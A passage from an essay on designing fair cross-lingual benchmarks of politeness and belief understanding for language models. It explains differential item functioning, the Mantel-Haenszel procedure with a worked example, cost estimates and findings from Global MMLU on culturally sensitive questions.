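It also helps to test different models from the ones that drafted the stories. *PILAPS* used three models to draft its Chinese stories and tested eight others, though one of the eight was a later version of a Gemini model used for drafting. It would make sense to keep the judges separate from the tested models too, since a judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own.

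### Testing whether a shared item is fair

If an item appears in several languages, researchers need to know whether it is equally hard in each for readers of equal ability. An item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

A gap in scores between two languages doesn't by itself show that an item works differently in them. Suppose high-scoring readers pass an item 80% of the time and lower-scoring readers 60% of the time, whatever their language. If 150 of the 200 English readers are high scorers but only 50 of the 200 Japanese readers are, then 75% of the English readers and 65% of the Japanese readers will pass. This gap comes entirely from the different mix of readers. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call such a gap impact, distinguish it from differential item functioning,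 and stress the need to "compare the comparable".

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure does this by comparing readers only with others who have similar total scores. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, has long used it. Here are invented results for another item, with 100 readers from each language in each band:

| Total score on the test | English: pass | English: fail | Japanese: pass | Japanese: fail |
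|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher band | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Lower band | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the higher band, the English readers' odds of passing are 80 to 20, or 4, and the Japanese readers' odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is therefore 4. In the lower band it is (60/40) / (30/70) = 3.5. To combine the bands, the procedure multiplies English passes by Japanese fails in each, divides by the number of readers in the band and adds up the results. It then divides that by the same sum for English fails and Japanese passes:

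Odds ratio = (80 × 50 / 200 + 60 × 70 / 200) / (20 × 50 / 200 + 40 × 30 / 200) = (20 + 21) / (5 + 6) ≈ 3.7

A ratio of 1 would mean that equally high scorers found the item equally hard in both languages. The Educational Testing Service converts the ratio to a scale called delta, on which 0 means no difference and a negative number means that the item is harder for the second group:

Delta = −2.35 × ln(3.7) ≈ −3.1

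The service sorts items into three classes, which Paek and Holland (2025) call negligible, medium and large. According to *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page on the website of the test-analysis program Winsteps, a large difference must be at least 1.5 delta units in either direction (an odds ratio of about 1.9), and the results must make it unlikely that the true difference is about 1 unit or less. This item is well past both limits.

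If only 20 people had read the item in each language, with the same percentages passing, the difference would count as negligible because chance could explain it. About 50 readers per language would be enough to classify this difference as large, while an odds ratio of 2 would require about 450 per language.

The procedure finds a difference but doesn't explain it, so the researchers should look at which wrong answers people chose. If nearly all the Japanese readers who failed chose the same option, the answer key may be wrong for Japan. If their choices were spread evenly across the wrong options, the translation may be confusing.

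### When the whole test leans one way

The method assumes that the total score is a fair measure of ability. Suppose all 20 items in a test follow English manners, and each is harder for Japanese readers by the same amount. A Japanese reader who would get 16 right on a fair test gets 11. The method compares her with English readers who also got 11 but are worse than she is at working out what people mean. She does about as well as they do on every item, so the method doesn't detect the bias.

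The problem can be worse when most of the test is skewed. If 18 of 20 items follow English manners and the other two are fair, the Japanese reader will do better on the fair items than English readers with the same total score. The procedure may then flag the fair items as biased in her favour, and a researcher who deleted them would leave only the unfair ones.

The researchers can match readers on separate items they have better reason to trust, such as false-belief stories and controls that state the convention. These items can also mislead, since a Mandarin verb for "think" can give away part of a false-belief answer. The best protection is to have Japanese speakers explain their answers. If they keep saying that a remark was ordinary good manners, the researchers should accept that explanation even when the statistics look reassuring.

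### A translated core with local additions

The readers for a full test of this kind may cost less than expected. Suppose each language has 100 convention items, each with one control, and 60 people answer each item and each control. That makes 12,000 answers, which would take 200 hours per language at a minute each, or 1,000 hours for five languages. At an assumed $15 an hour, the readers would cost $15,000. Recruiting them would add to this, as would authors, reviewers and translators. XToM reports difficulty finding qualified native speakers for more languages, although the survey of 90 societies suggests that large samples are possible if many participants are students.

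The fairness test takes more time because it needs more readers. Giving 450 people all 200 items would take 1,500 hours per language, compared with 300 hours for 40 shared items.

This is a good argument for a small translated core with local additions. The core would contain false-belief and knowledge items, plus some controls originally written in different languages. Each language's test would include the core, so researchers could compare results between languages once they had tested people in each. Items that rely on unexplained conventions would be local, and researchers would use them to compare models with each other and with people in that community.

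A large study of a translated exam supports keeping the two scores apart. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), 200 people reviewed 2,850 questions from the English exam MMLU. About 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and most of the cultural references were Western. The share was about 3% in science, technology and mathematics and 100% for questions about moral scenarios.

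The researchers then ranked 14 models on these culturally sensitive questions, on the remaining questions and on the whole reviewed set. In an average language, the models' ranks on the culturally sensitive questions differed from their overall ranks by 7.3 places, compared with 3.7 on the remaining questions. These figures appear to be totals for all 14 models, so a typical model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. Part of the difference arises because the remaining questions make up 72% of the whole set and so largely determine its ranking. But rankings also moved more on the sensitive questions in a smaller version with equal numbers of both kinds. The effect is probably real but modest, and a test of manners might well show a larger one.

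Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two sets separately, and they acknowledge that labelling questions as culturally sensitive doesn't add material from other cultures to the exam. Translating the core doesn't add any either, but the core is the easiest part to extend, so a developer might run it in 40 languages, skip the local items and advertise a model that understands speakers of all 40. The benchmark's makers could discourage this by giving the core a modest name, such as "belief tracking", and publishing no combined score.

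### Dialects, change and stereotypes

Even local items can make a community look too uniform. Algeria and Saudi Arabia share a written language but not all their norms, and where they differ, a single Arabic answer key would match one country or neither. A team can't cover every town, but it can report where its readers lived, how old they were and when they answered, and avoid calling the result "Arabic politeness". A later team can then add readers from Oman or repeat the survey in ten years.

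An answer key can also treat a common habit as a rule that everyone in a country follows. Developers also use benchmarks to train models. Training on taarof, a form of Iranian politeness, raised one model's score, but it also led the model to use a phrase about guests in its home when the setting was a cinema. An Iranian who wants a plain answer could find such a model tiresome. Recording disagreement about the right answers in the key reduces this risk.

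The items should also include people who depart from local custom. Suppose Sara's aunt in Tehran knows that Sara says exactly what she wants. When Sara turns down tea, her aunt should believe her. A model that has learned only that Iranians refuse the first offer will get this wrong.
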